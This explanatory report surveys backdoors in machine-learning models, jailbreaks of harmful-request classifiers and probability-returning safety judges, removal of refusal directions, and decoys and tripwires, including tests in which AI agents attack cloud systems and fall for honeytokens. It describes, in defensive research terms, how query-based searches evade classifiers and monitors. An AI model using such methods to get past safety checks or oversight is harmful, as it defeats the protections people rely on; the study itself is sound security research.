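Backdoors with meaning-based triggers can similarly respond to related inputs that the attacker didn't choose. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. This made the backdoor less precise and would have given a defender more chances to find it by accident.

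### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly and get it approved. The paper gives two constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

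One construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature. The backdoor sets the answer if the signature is valid, and the original classifier sets it otherwise.

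Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm that can only query the backdoored classifier can distinguish it from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography makes the same assumption. Someone who can read the classifier's weights may notice the signature check but still can't find an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one either.

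The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction in it. Distinguishing these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But the trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who learns it from one altered application can use it on others. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both hidden from someone who has the weights and impossible to copy.

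These theorems explain why testing inputs can't show that a model is free of backdoors. Suppose a random input has a one in 2^128 chance of activating the backdoor. A defender who ran a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding it. Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help against the signature construction, because the model responds to a nearly valid signature as it would to any other invalid one, which leaves a search with nothing to follow. Neural Cleanse works only because ordinary training tends to produce backdoors that respond to inputs close to the trigger.

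A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the classifier's answers. It works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who expects this defence can make larger changes. Adding more noise to counter them makes the classifier less accurate.

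The proofs do not cover today's chatbots, but they now cover more than the simple networks of 2022. According to Khilar's review, later researchers extended the results to pretrained image models, and others built backdoors in some deep networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect from the weights.

### Poisoned data cannot hide every secret

The attackers in these proofs control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers might only be able to poison the training data, by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Kaneko proves that this limits how well they can hide the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Training that installs a rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and obtain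 a model that recognises the triggers. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with inputs of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the backdoor depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' copies of the rule reached 85–93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using 16 secret multipliers, and both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

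The single position is a 4-bit secret, and the multipliers contain 160 bits. Each label carries about one bit, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the multipliers from little more than 160 labelled examples. Training failed with far more examples than that, so the obstacle was computation rather than a lack of information.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the defender already has plenty of labelled triggers, which are usually hard to find. Kaneko measured this too, using rules that required up to ten strings at once. Defenders who were given correct labels needed about as many examples as the attackers. When they had to obtain examples with an existing trigger reconstruction tool, they needed roughly three times as many for rules with three to eight strings, and with ten strings most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000. Splitting a trigger into more parts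 can therefore add more work for the defender than for the attacker.

### Triggers that prove ownership

An owner can test whether a suspicious model was stolen by checking it for agreed answers to secret inputs, but a single match is weak evidence. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving each agreed answer, a test with one input will falsely accuse it 10% of the time. If the owner uses 20 separate inputs and requires at least ten matches, the chance of a false accusation falls to about seven in a million, and a thief must spoil at least 11 of the 20 answers to avoid detection.

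That calculation assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If all 20 carry the same small pattern, a thief who reconstructs it can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues' retraining method reduced the success rate of every backdoor they tried it on from at least 97% to below 7%. The model stores an owner's trigger in much the same way as an attacker's. *BackFlush* (2026) presents a removal method that reduced the success rate of several types of trigger from 95–99% to below 1%. The method is meant to preserve watermarks, but a thief would have no reason to preserve the owner's.

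Checking ownership also reveals the secret to whoever runs the suspect model, because they see the inputs. Triggers based on digital signatures would keep the secret safe, since seeing some of them doesn't help anyone make more. But a thief with the weights might recognise the signature check and remove it.

### The trapdoor defence

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan and colleagues, 2019) proposed planting triggers as bait to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker usually finds such a change by using the model's responses to search for the easiest route to a wrong label. The designers create an especially easy route by training a backdoor into the model, and they record its signature, the pattern of internal activity that the backdoor produces. The detector flags any new input that produces activity too similar to the signature.

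The honeypot defence caught standard attacks with near-perfect accuracy. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, then attacked the basic version after receiving its code from the designers. The detector caught 0% of the new adversarial inputs, even though they stayed within the original limits on how much an input could change. A screen recording of the whole attack lasts two and a half hours.

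Carlini also reports that the detector's AUC, the chance that a random adversarial input looks more suspicious than a random innocent one, fell to 0.02, when guessing would give 0.5. The adversarial inputs therefore resembled the signature even less than innocent inputs did. A two-sided test, like the one for inverted watermarks, would have caught most of them, unless the attacker had aimed for scores in the middle of the innocent range.

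Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers of the network, which countered Carlini's attack. In their published paper, they acknowledge that attacks tailored to trapdoors weaken the defence, and they call their results for possible remedies preliminary. In 2021, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* reported another successful attack, on a version whose signatures used randomly selected neurons. The defence's designers confirmed that the adversarial inputs evaded detection.

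A richer pattern protects a defender's trapdoor less than it protects an attacker's backdoor. A backdoor's trigger only has to work for someone who already knows it, so the attacker can make it as hard to find as training allows. A trapdoor has to catch attackers who don't know it, so it must be easy to find by searching. Varying its signature makes it harder to avoid on purpose, but other inputs can still make the model give a wrong label, and the defence fails if an attacker finds one that the detector doesn't recognise.

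## How well do classifiers that block harmful requests hold when attackers see only "blocked" or "allowed"?

The best classifiers for blocking harmful requests have withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people. But automated searches that received only "blocked" or "allowed" in response have defeated them, after hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans.

### Where the classifier sits

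A refusal classifier can check requests before the language model reads them, or check replies, either once they are complete or while the model writes them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier for requests and another for replies as the model writes them. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once this score passes a threshold. Users don't have to wait for a finished reply, but they may read part of a harmful answer before the system stops it.

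The language model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so a request can fail at three points, and a user who gets a refusal may not know which one caused it. A reply that breaks off midway reveals more, because it points to the output classifier and shows roughly where the text became suspicious. If the system could stop a 500-token reply at any token, the stopping point could carry up to about nine bits of information.

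An attacker whose request gets through still has to find out whether the answer is right. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, notes that a real attacker could check only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult.

Separate checks on requests and replies can miss harm that is apparent only from the two together. Anthropic has since replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each reply alongside its request. This classifier is part of the layered system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

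### Thousands of hours of attacks by people

The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues used the list and a language model without refusal training to generate requests and replies of both kinds. They then translated and reworded these examples and put some into the style of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on the results, along with harmless requests to limit false alarms. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain.

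The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on nearly all the questions in a field. Building a complicated weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method works at every step.

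Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), a figure based partly on self-reports.

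None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The most successful participant got full-detail answers to six questions across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers for chemical weapons only. These cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a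 false positive rate of about 1.74%.

The low refusal rate and the record against human attackers therefore come from different versions, because the improved classifiers had faced only prepared attacks, not the people who attacked the strict prototype. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system built with the newer technique. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

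That demonstration was easier for attackers than a live service because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In a live service, Anthropic could investigate people who kept triggering the classifiers and close any gaps they found.

Sharma and colleagues also tested parts of the defence separately, on a sample of the queries from the first contest. About 14% of these queries succeeded against a model that had only its own refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The queries were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

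### What 660,000 queries imply

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them. In February 2026, its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that "blocked" or "allowed" responses alone were enough to find universal jailbreaks against two deployed classifiers. The attack took about 660,000 queries ($330) against Anthropic's and about 800,000 ($210) against OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5.

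Each query cost about 0.05 cents in the first case and 0.03 cents in the second, so money is hardly a barrier. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers used more than twice as many queries as the whole public demonstration had chats.

The number of blocked attempts is a larger obstacle for attackers. A search needs both "blocked" and "allowed" answers to make progress, so the attacker has to keep submitting requests that the classifier may block, and each block can leave a record. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans and says that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on standard accounts. If a classifier blocked half of 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for patterns across many requests.

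*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on this work, also assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. Adding randomness would probably not help much. Randomly reversing one answer in ten would only about double the theoretical minimum number of queries an attacker needs, and it would block a tenth of the innocent requests the classifier would otherwise allow.

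The prices don't include the researchers' labor. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers who can make fewer queries. Once someone has developed the attack, however, software can repeat it cheaply. UK AISI withheld some details for this reason, and both companies have developed specific countermeasures. The tests took place in November 2025, so the query counts may not apply to later versions.

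Expert time is another measure of attacker effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although testers still broke every system. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance across models (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the gains to investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models.

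Anthropic plans to combine classifiers with detecting successful jailbreaks and improving its defences in response. It still considers its protections a constraint on new releases. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

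### Judges that return probabilities

Some newer safety judges return more than a yes or no. With a typed decision model, a developer sets the questions and their possible answers in advance, and the model returns a probability for each answer rather than text. A developer might ask whether a message is harmful, receive a probability of 0.82 for yes, and block every message that scores at least 0.70. TypeSafe AI's Jev, the first deployed model of this kind, usually answers in under a second and costs about four cents per million input tokens.

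*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared Jev with five general-purpose language models acting as judges and with two types of classifier built for filtering. To screen users' requests, Jev and the language models answered four yes-or-no questions about possible harm and rated its severity. Software then converted the five answers into an action, such as pass, review or block. Without an attack, Jev and GPT-6 Astra each caught 79 of 100 harmful requests, but Jev flagged 27 of 100 harmless ones and GPT-6 Astra flagged 15.

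The researchers then tested whether hiding the probabilities protects a judge. For each judge, they took the 50 blocked requests closest to passing and ran an automatic search limited to eight queries per request.

| What guided the search | Got past Jev | Got past GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the harmful-request question | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Action only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
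| A score based on all five answers | 3 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Hiding the probabilities made no clear difference to the success rate, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate effect. Hiding them did slow successful searches against Jev, which took a median of six queries when the attacker saw only the action and four when the attacker saw probabilities.

Hiding scores had a far larger effect in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but the search in the new study could make much less use of detailed feedback. It chose from nine prepared changes, which allow only about 500 combinations, and stopped after eight queries.

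The attack also didn't work better when the search used all five answers instead of one. Its success rate dropped slightly, but the drops are within chance. The judge asked the same five questions in both cases and only the search's target changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge with five questions is harder to fool than a judge with one. In a separate test of how closely the answers are linked, text aimed at one question changed Jev's answers to the others by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, compared with up to 0.20 for two of the language models. An attack on all the questions at once could have a larger effect.

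A classifier's probabilities can help a defender who keeps them private. The most effective attack on Jev's screening of requests weakened 19 of its 79 correct flags, and seven of those requests passed. Jev's confidence was low in all seven cases, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have caught them. Under the same attack, 56% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged got through. Li and colleagues caution that not all of these passes were mistakes, because the altered messages asked for less harmful information.

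Jev did worse at detecting phishing emails than harmful requests. Without an attack it caught only 62% of them, and combining two kinds of forgery that had never worked on harmful requests got 29% of the caught emails through. Llama Guard 3, Meta's purpose-built safety classifier, had the largest failure. Adding a single sentence made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. Phishing has no single telltale sign, so a judge has to weigh many clues together, which Li and colleagues think may explain Jev's worse performance.

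### What a larger query budget finds

Eight queries are too few to show how a judge behaves against a persistent attacker. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) first tried standard prompt injections on Jev, but they changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 tests. It then ran an automatic search that used the probabilities Jev returned and made up to 2,000 queries per document. The search changed a confident, correct answer for 58 of 180 documents, with a median of 1,380 queries per success. A full search took about two minutes and cost about $0.10 for an email.

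The results also held for documents not used in the search. For each of nine datasets, the researchers used ten documents to find one short addition, which then changed Jev's answer for 43% of new documents, while a neutral note changed none. One of these additions worked on 90–100% of the documents in five other tasks. An attacker could therefore do all the searching on one application and then attack another without sending it any test queries, so the second application's owner would have no failed attempts to notice.

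Most of the tasks were ordinary classification, such as deciding whether a news story was about sport. In two tests closer to safety work, Jev judged records of AI agents' actions, and the attack made it accept nine of 30 unsafe records in one collection and one of 30 in the other.

Liu and colleagues used probabilities throughout, so they didn't measure how many queries the attack would need with yes-or-no answers. Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that the attack would need more queries. TypeSafe could slow the attack by returning only a decision, but developers who use the probabilities to send uncertain cases to a reviewer would lose that option.

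### One direction inside the model

A language model's own refusals can also depend on a narrow signal. Each layer of the model represents text as a list of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depended largely on one direction in the activations, much as a correlation detector's answer depends on one weighted sum. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

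Only someone who can change a model's internal activity can erase the direction completely, so the finding matters most for models whose weights are public or stolen. But attackers who can only send prompts may be exploiting the same weakness. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured the refusal signal under six kinds of jailbreak prompt and found that all six reduced it, by as much as 83%.

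Later researchers found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, and found such regions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Two of these directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet strengthening or weakening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

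A model with several directions doesn't necessarily have several independent checks. Coalson and Hong found that, in four models, erasing one direction made attacks succeed far more often. They call this design "fail-open", because the model complies when part of its refusal mechanism fails.

Repetitive training examples may be one cause. If most of the refusals a model learns from begin with "I'm sorry", each example pushes the model's activations in a similar direction. Labunets studied this in a model with about a billion parameters in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026). Labunets measured how widely refusal is spread using the stable rank, which is the total squared strength in all directions divided by the squared strength in the strongest one. It is 1 if all the strength lies in one direction and 4 if it is spread evenly over four.

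The stable rank of the training refusals' first tokens is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. The refusal signal inside the original model had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings for the refusals. More varied openings spread the refusal signal over more directions, and erasing a single direction did less damage. Labunets didn't test erasing several directions at once, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

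### Training refusal to survive damage

Coalson and Hong trained models more directly to keep refusing when part of the refusal mechanism fails. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, blocked it along with those found earlier, and trained the model to refuse without them. To limit unnecessary refusals, they also trained the model to keep answering harmless requests as it had before.

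The tests covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Across six kinds of jailbreak, the method cut the average attack success rate from about 28% to 1.6%. Three of the six attacks searched for weaknesses in each defended model rather than reusing old prompts. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against the best competing method, a difference that could be chance. However, models trained with the new method answered 88.5% of harmless test requests, compared with 77.6% for that competitor.

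A comparison on Llama 3 8B gives stronger evidence that independent directions matter. When Coalson and Hong erased all ten directions, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version in which each round blocked only the newest direction, so the model could still rely on earlier ones. Erasing this version's directions raised the success rate from 0% to 97%, even though it also had several directions that could cause refusal.

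With this method, one type of jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma 2 9B, while two competing methods stopped it completely. Llama 2 7B became overcautious, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 72% to 46%. The result for Llama 3 covers only the ten directions found during training, so an attacker might find another way to weaken refusal.

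Other training methods have also made refusal harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews several defences against abliteration, a common name for removing refusal from a model. One method trained Llama 3 8B to withstand the loss of its refusal direction and cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another added decoy directions to mislead attackers' estimates of the refusal direction and cut a removal tool's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. According to the review, defences that mislead this estimate may stop being useful if attackers find ways to remove refusal without estimating a direction.

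## Do tripwires still work once an intruder expects them?

Tripwires often catch intruders who expect them, because knowing that a network contains traps doesn't reveal where they are. They fail when the intruder can recognise a decoy, reach the target without passing one, or finish before anyone acts on the alarm.

### From fake files to memory canaries

The fictitious patient record is a decoy file. A decoy credential is a password or access key that no legitimate user needs, left where an intruder might look. Security staff call both honeytokens. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes tripwires, meant to reveal an intruder, from honeypots, meant to let defenders watch how an intruder works. A honeypot can also act as a tripwire, since no legitimate user has a reason to visit it.

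Other tripwires guard one particular thing. A decoy password sits beside a user's real one in a website's password file. A memory canary is a random value that a program keeps in memory and checks for changes.

A defender can also set an alarm to go off when a score computed from a language model's internal activity crosses a threshold. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) combines this with decoy credentials to detect, before any output appears, that an AI agent is about to leak a password. Unlike a decoy, this alarm depends on a score that innocent activity also produces, so its threshold has to balance false alarms against missed detections, as a watermark detector's does. Training can sometimes lower such a score without changing the behaviour.

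### How many decoys are enough?

Suppose a folder holds 100 files, one of them a decoy, and an intruder opens five at random. The intruder avoids the decoy 95% of the time. If 20 of the 100 files are decoys, the first file is real with probability 80/100, the second with probability 79/99, and so on. The chance of opening five real files is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

| Files opened | Escapes with 1 decoy | Escapes with 20 decoys |
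|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 32% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 50% | about 1 in 11 million |

A single decoy is enough to catch someone who copies the whole folder. Catching someone who opens only a few files takes many more.

These figures assume that the decoys look real. An intruder who can recognise all of them always escapes, however many there are. With 20 decoys, an intruder who recognises each one half the time escapes about 55% of the time, compared with 32% for one who can't recognise any.

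*Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives the chance that an intruder who uses one credential at random will use a decoy as k/(m + k), where m is the number of real credentials and k is the number of decoys. With four decoys and one working key, the chance of detection is 80%, or 76% if the alarm misses one decoy use in 20. Adding decoys makes the intruder more likely to use one, but doesn't make the alarm more reliable. The paper adds that the formula can fail if some clue shows which credential works.

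Decoys made from a template often contain clues that give them away. *PHANTOM* (2026) gives the example of a cloud access key in the correct format but with a generic user name. Real credentials reflect the organisation that issued them, and an intruder can tune scanning software to flag credentials whose names or apparent randomness don't fit.

### Nineteen false passwords

Websites usually store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A thief with the file of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing several false passwords with each real one. A thief who cracks all k passwords for an account can then test them only by logging in.

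If the false passwords are as plausible as the real one, a thief choosing among k passwords sets off an alarm with probability (k − 1)/k. For the recommended k = 20, with one real password and 19 decoys, the detection rate is 95%, the same as the formula for decoy credentials gives. A thief who tries one password on each of two accounts has one chance in 400 of avoiding an alarm.

The login server can't keep a record of which password is real, because a thief could steal that too. Juels and Rivest put this information on a separate server, the honeychecker, which stores only a number for each user, such as 7 if the seventh password is the real one. When someone logs in with any of the 20 passwords, the login server sends that password's position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the number is wrong. A thief who breaks into only the honeychecker gets positions but no passwords.

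Plausible decoys are hard to make. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) warns that random strings and simple typing errors often fail as decoys, because attackers can train models on leaked passwords to pick out the fakes. If a thief can rule out 15 of the 19 decoys, the detection rate falls to 80%. But Juels and Rivest argue that even a 25% chance of detection may be enough to expose a thief who uses the file widely. At 25% per account, the chance of detection over ten accounts is 94%.

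An attacker may also set off the alarm on purpose. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) considers someone who hasn't stolen the password file but knows a user's password and tries to guess the false ones, so that the site falsely detects a breach. The site can make this harder by waiting for two different false passwords before it raises the alarm, but this gives a real thief a second try and doubles the chance of getting in undetected from 5% to 10%.

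### Why a long secret can fall quickly

A program stores input in a reserved space in memory, near the address of the instruction to run next. If faulty code accepts more input than fits, the excess can overwrite that address and give an attacker control. A canary is a value placed between the two, so the excess has to overwrite it before reaching the address. The program checks the canary before it uses the address, and stops if the value has changed. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) traces the idea to an early defence called StackGuard.

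A canary with seven random bytes has 2^56 possible values. An attacker who overwrites the whole canary has to guess all seven bytes at once, but one who overwrites only the first byte can test it separately, because the program keeps running only if the guess was right. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing the seven bytes one at a time takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses, and about 900 on average.

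The attacker still learns only whether the program crashed or kept running. That is enough to find the secret because the attacker can check it one part at a time, as with the weights of a correlation detector. An eighth random byte would multiply the number of possible values by 256 but add only 256 guesses.

The attack also needs the canary to stay the same after a crash. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) notes that this can happen when a program forks (makes copies of itself). A server may use a new copy for each visitor, and every copy inherits the same canary. A wrong guess crashes only one copy, so the attacker can try again on the next.

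If the program chooses a new canary after each failure, a correct first byte is worthless as soon as the attacker gets the second one wrong. The attacker now has to guess the entire value without a single mistake. *PACStack* (2019), which describes a related memory defence, gives the number of guesses needed to succeed with probability p against a b-bit secret that changes after every failure:

log(1 − p) / log(1 − 2^−b)

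| Random bytes in the canary | Most guesses needed if the value is reused and each byte can be tested | Guesses for a 50% chance if the value changes after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 3 billion |
| 7 | 1,792 | 50 quadrillion |

A four-byte canary that changes after each failed guess is therefore far harder to guess than a seven-byte one that stays the same. But replacing all the canaries in each new copy of a program slows it considerably, according to *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries*. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) likewise gives performance as the reason programs don't usually recompute their canaries each time a function runs. PACStack also mentions a proposal to restart every copy once failures pass a set number, which would make repeated guessing itself a tripwire. None of these defenses helps if another fault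 lets the attacker read the canary directly.

### Professional attackers among decoys

The best evidence on human intruders comes from *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment with 123 professionals who test networks by attacking them. Each participant had a day to attack a simulated network of 50 computers. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real computers but resisted every attack. Some participants in each group learned beforehand that there might be deception on the network.

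Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. Only one correctly identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes. There was evidence that 13 participants without decoys and six with them had copied valuable files, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the decoys fooled anyone, because a single packet sent to a decoy counted as an alert. Many attackers begin by scanning the whole network, which sends packets to the decoys too. Attempts to log in to a decoy are better evidence. Of the 30 people who faced decoys without a warning, 22 tried to log in to one, compared with 11 of the 30 who were warned.

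But the warned participants set off their first alert sooner, after 11.7 minutes on average compared with 20.6 for the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. Participants faced no real consequences for getting caught, so actual criminals might be more careful.

In an earlier pilot described by USENIX, a computing association, experts who knew about the decoys became more cautious but still couldn't identify them. They avoided computers running Windows XP and focused on those running Windows 7, although both groups included real machines and decoys. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organisations prefer to keep their decoys secret. The experiments suggest that these organisations might gain from announcing that they have decoys, as long as they don't say where.

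### AI agents that take the bait

AI models take bait even more readily than people do, at least in a written exercise. In *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models 174 short extracts from computer systems, such as file lists and web server logs, and asked what they would attack. They report that the models chose planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. When a model's reasoning identified something as a trap, the model still chose to attack it 73% of the time.

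hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered a single prompt, with no tools or memory. Marking a suspicious file in a questionnaire also costs nothing, whereas an agent in a real network risks losing its access.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, let ten leading models attack a live test environment on Amazon's cloud in 951 runs. Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries* that telling a model about possible deception could dramatically reduce full compromises. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy had already raised the alarm, a median of eight minutes before the first critical action.

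An early alarm is useful only if someone or something acts on it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a later test in which agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs despite ordinary decoys, because nothing cut them off. In 41 of those runs they did so within five minutes, which leaves a human responder very little time.

Tracebit then added more deceptions, including a false security report that labelled real targets as decoys. With four of the seven models, this report alone cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 to two out of 40, because the models avoided systems that they wrongly identified as tripwires. All nine deceptions together stopped those four models, but another model, Astra, still succeeded in eight of ten runs. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

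### What a prepared agent recognises

Most tests of decoys use attackers that haven't been taught to recognise them, so the results may not show much about how decoys perform against an adaptive adversary. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed the decoys and traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* to exploit weaknesses in language models, such as their limited memory. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) note in *Rouxii* that these defences protected all 11 machines in one test, but that the attackers had no special knowledge of deception.

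Cordeiro and colleagues gave that knowledge to three openly available models. Unprepared attackers identified 19% of the honeypots they met. When the prompt also explained the known signs of a honeypot, the figure rose to 97%, and the models mistook a real service for a honeypot in only one of 142 cases. Both groups saw almost the same evidence, but the unprepared attackers usually didn't realise what it meant.

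In the folder with 20 decoys, a recognition rate of 19% would raise the intruder's chance of escape from 32% to about 39%, and a rate of 97% would raise it to about 96%. The experiment used three well-known honeypot programs whose faults researchers had already published, so a decoy made for one organisation should be harder to recognise. Still, a general warning about traps made people and models cautious, while a description of what the traps look like let models tell real from fake.

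### Putting the trap on the path

An agent that already has a route to its target may never look at a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) left a working access key exposed in a test system and placed decoys elsewhere. A small language model took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. This happened in both sessions with decoys. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate but enough to show the problem.

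Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model. The model knew where to look for a key and where to use it.

| What the model found in place of the key | Sessions in which it copied the records | Sessions in which it lost access |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft just as well as replacing it with a decoy. The decoy also identified the attacker and cut it off, which matters if the system has other weaknesses the attacker might find next.

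Other tests also suggest that a decoy's position matters. According to a review in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a system called Agent-Trap placed decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website and reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another system, AgentSnare, used a trail of clues to lead agents into a fake machine, and none broke into the real one in 15 tasks with three attempts each. The tests differed in other ways, so position may not explain the whole gap.

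### Why one silent bit can be enough

A silent alarm alerts only the defender when someone touches a decoy. To the intruder, a decoy file opens like any other, so nothing the intruder sees reveals where the decoys are. The watermark detectors that sensitivity attacks defeated also gave one-bit answers, but the attacker could see each answer and use it to choose the next query.

An intruder who loses access learns that something went wrong, but too late to act on it. If a website only rejected false passwords, a thief with 20 candidates would find the real one after 10.5 tries on average. If the first false password locks the account, the thief has a 5% chance of getting in. Juels and Rivest also suggest letting the thief log in to a honeypot, which keeps the thief out of the real system without revealing that the password was false.

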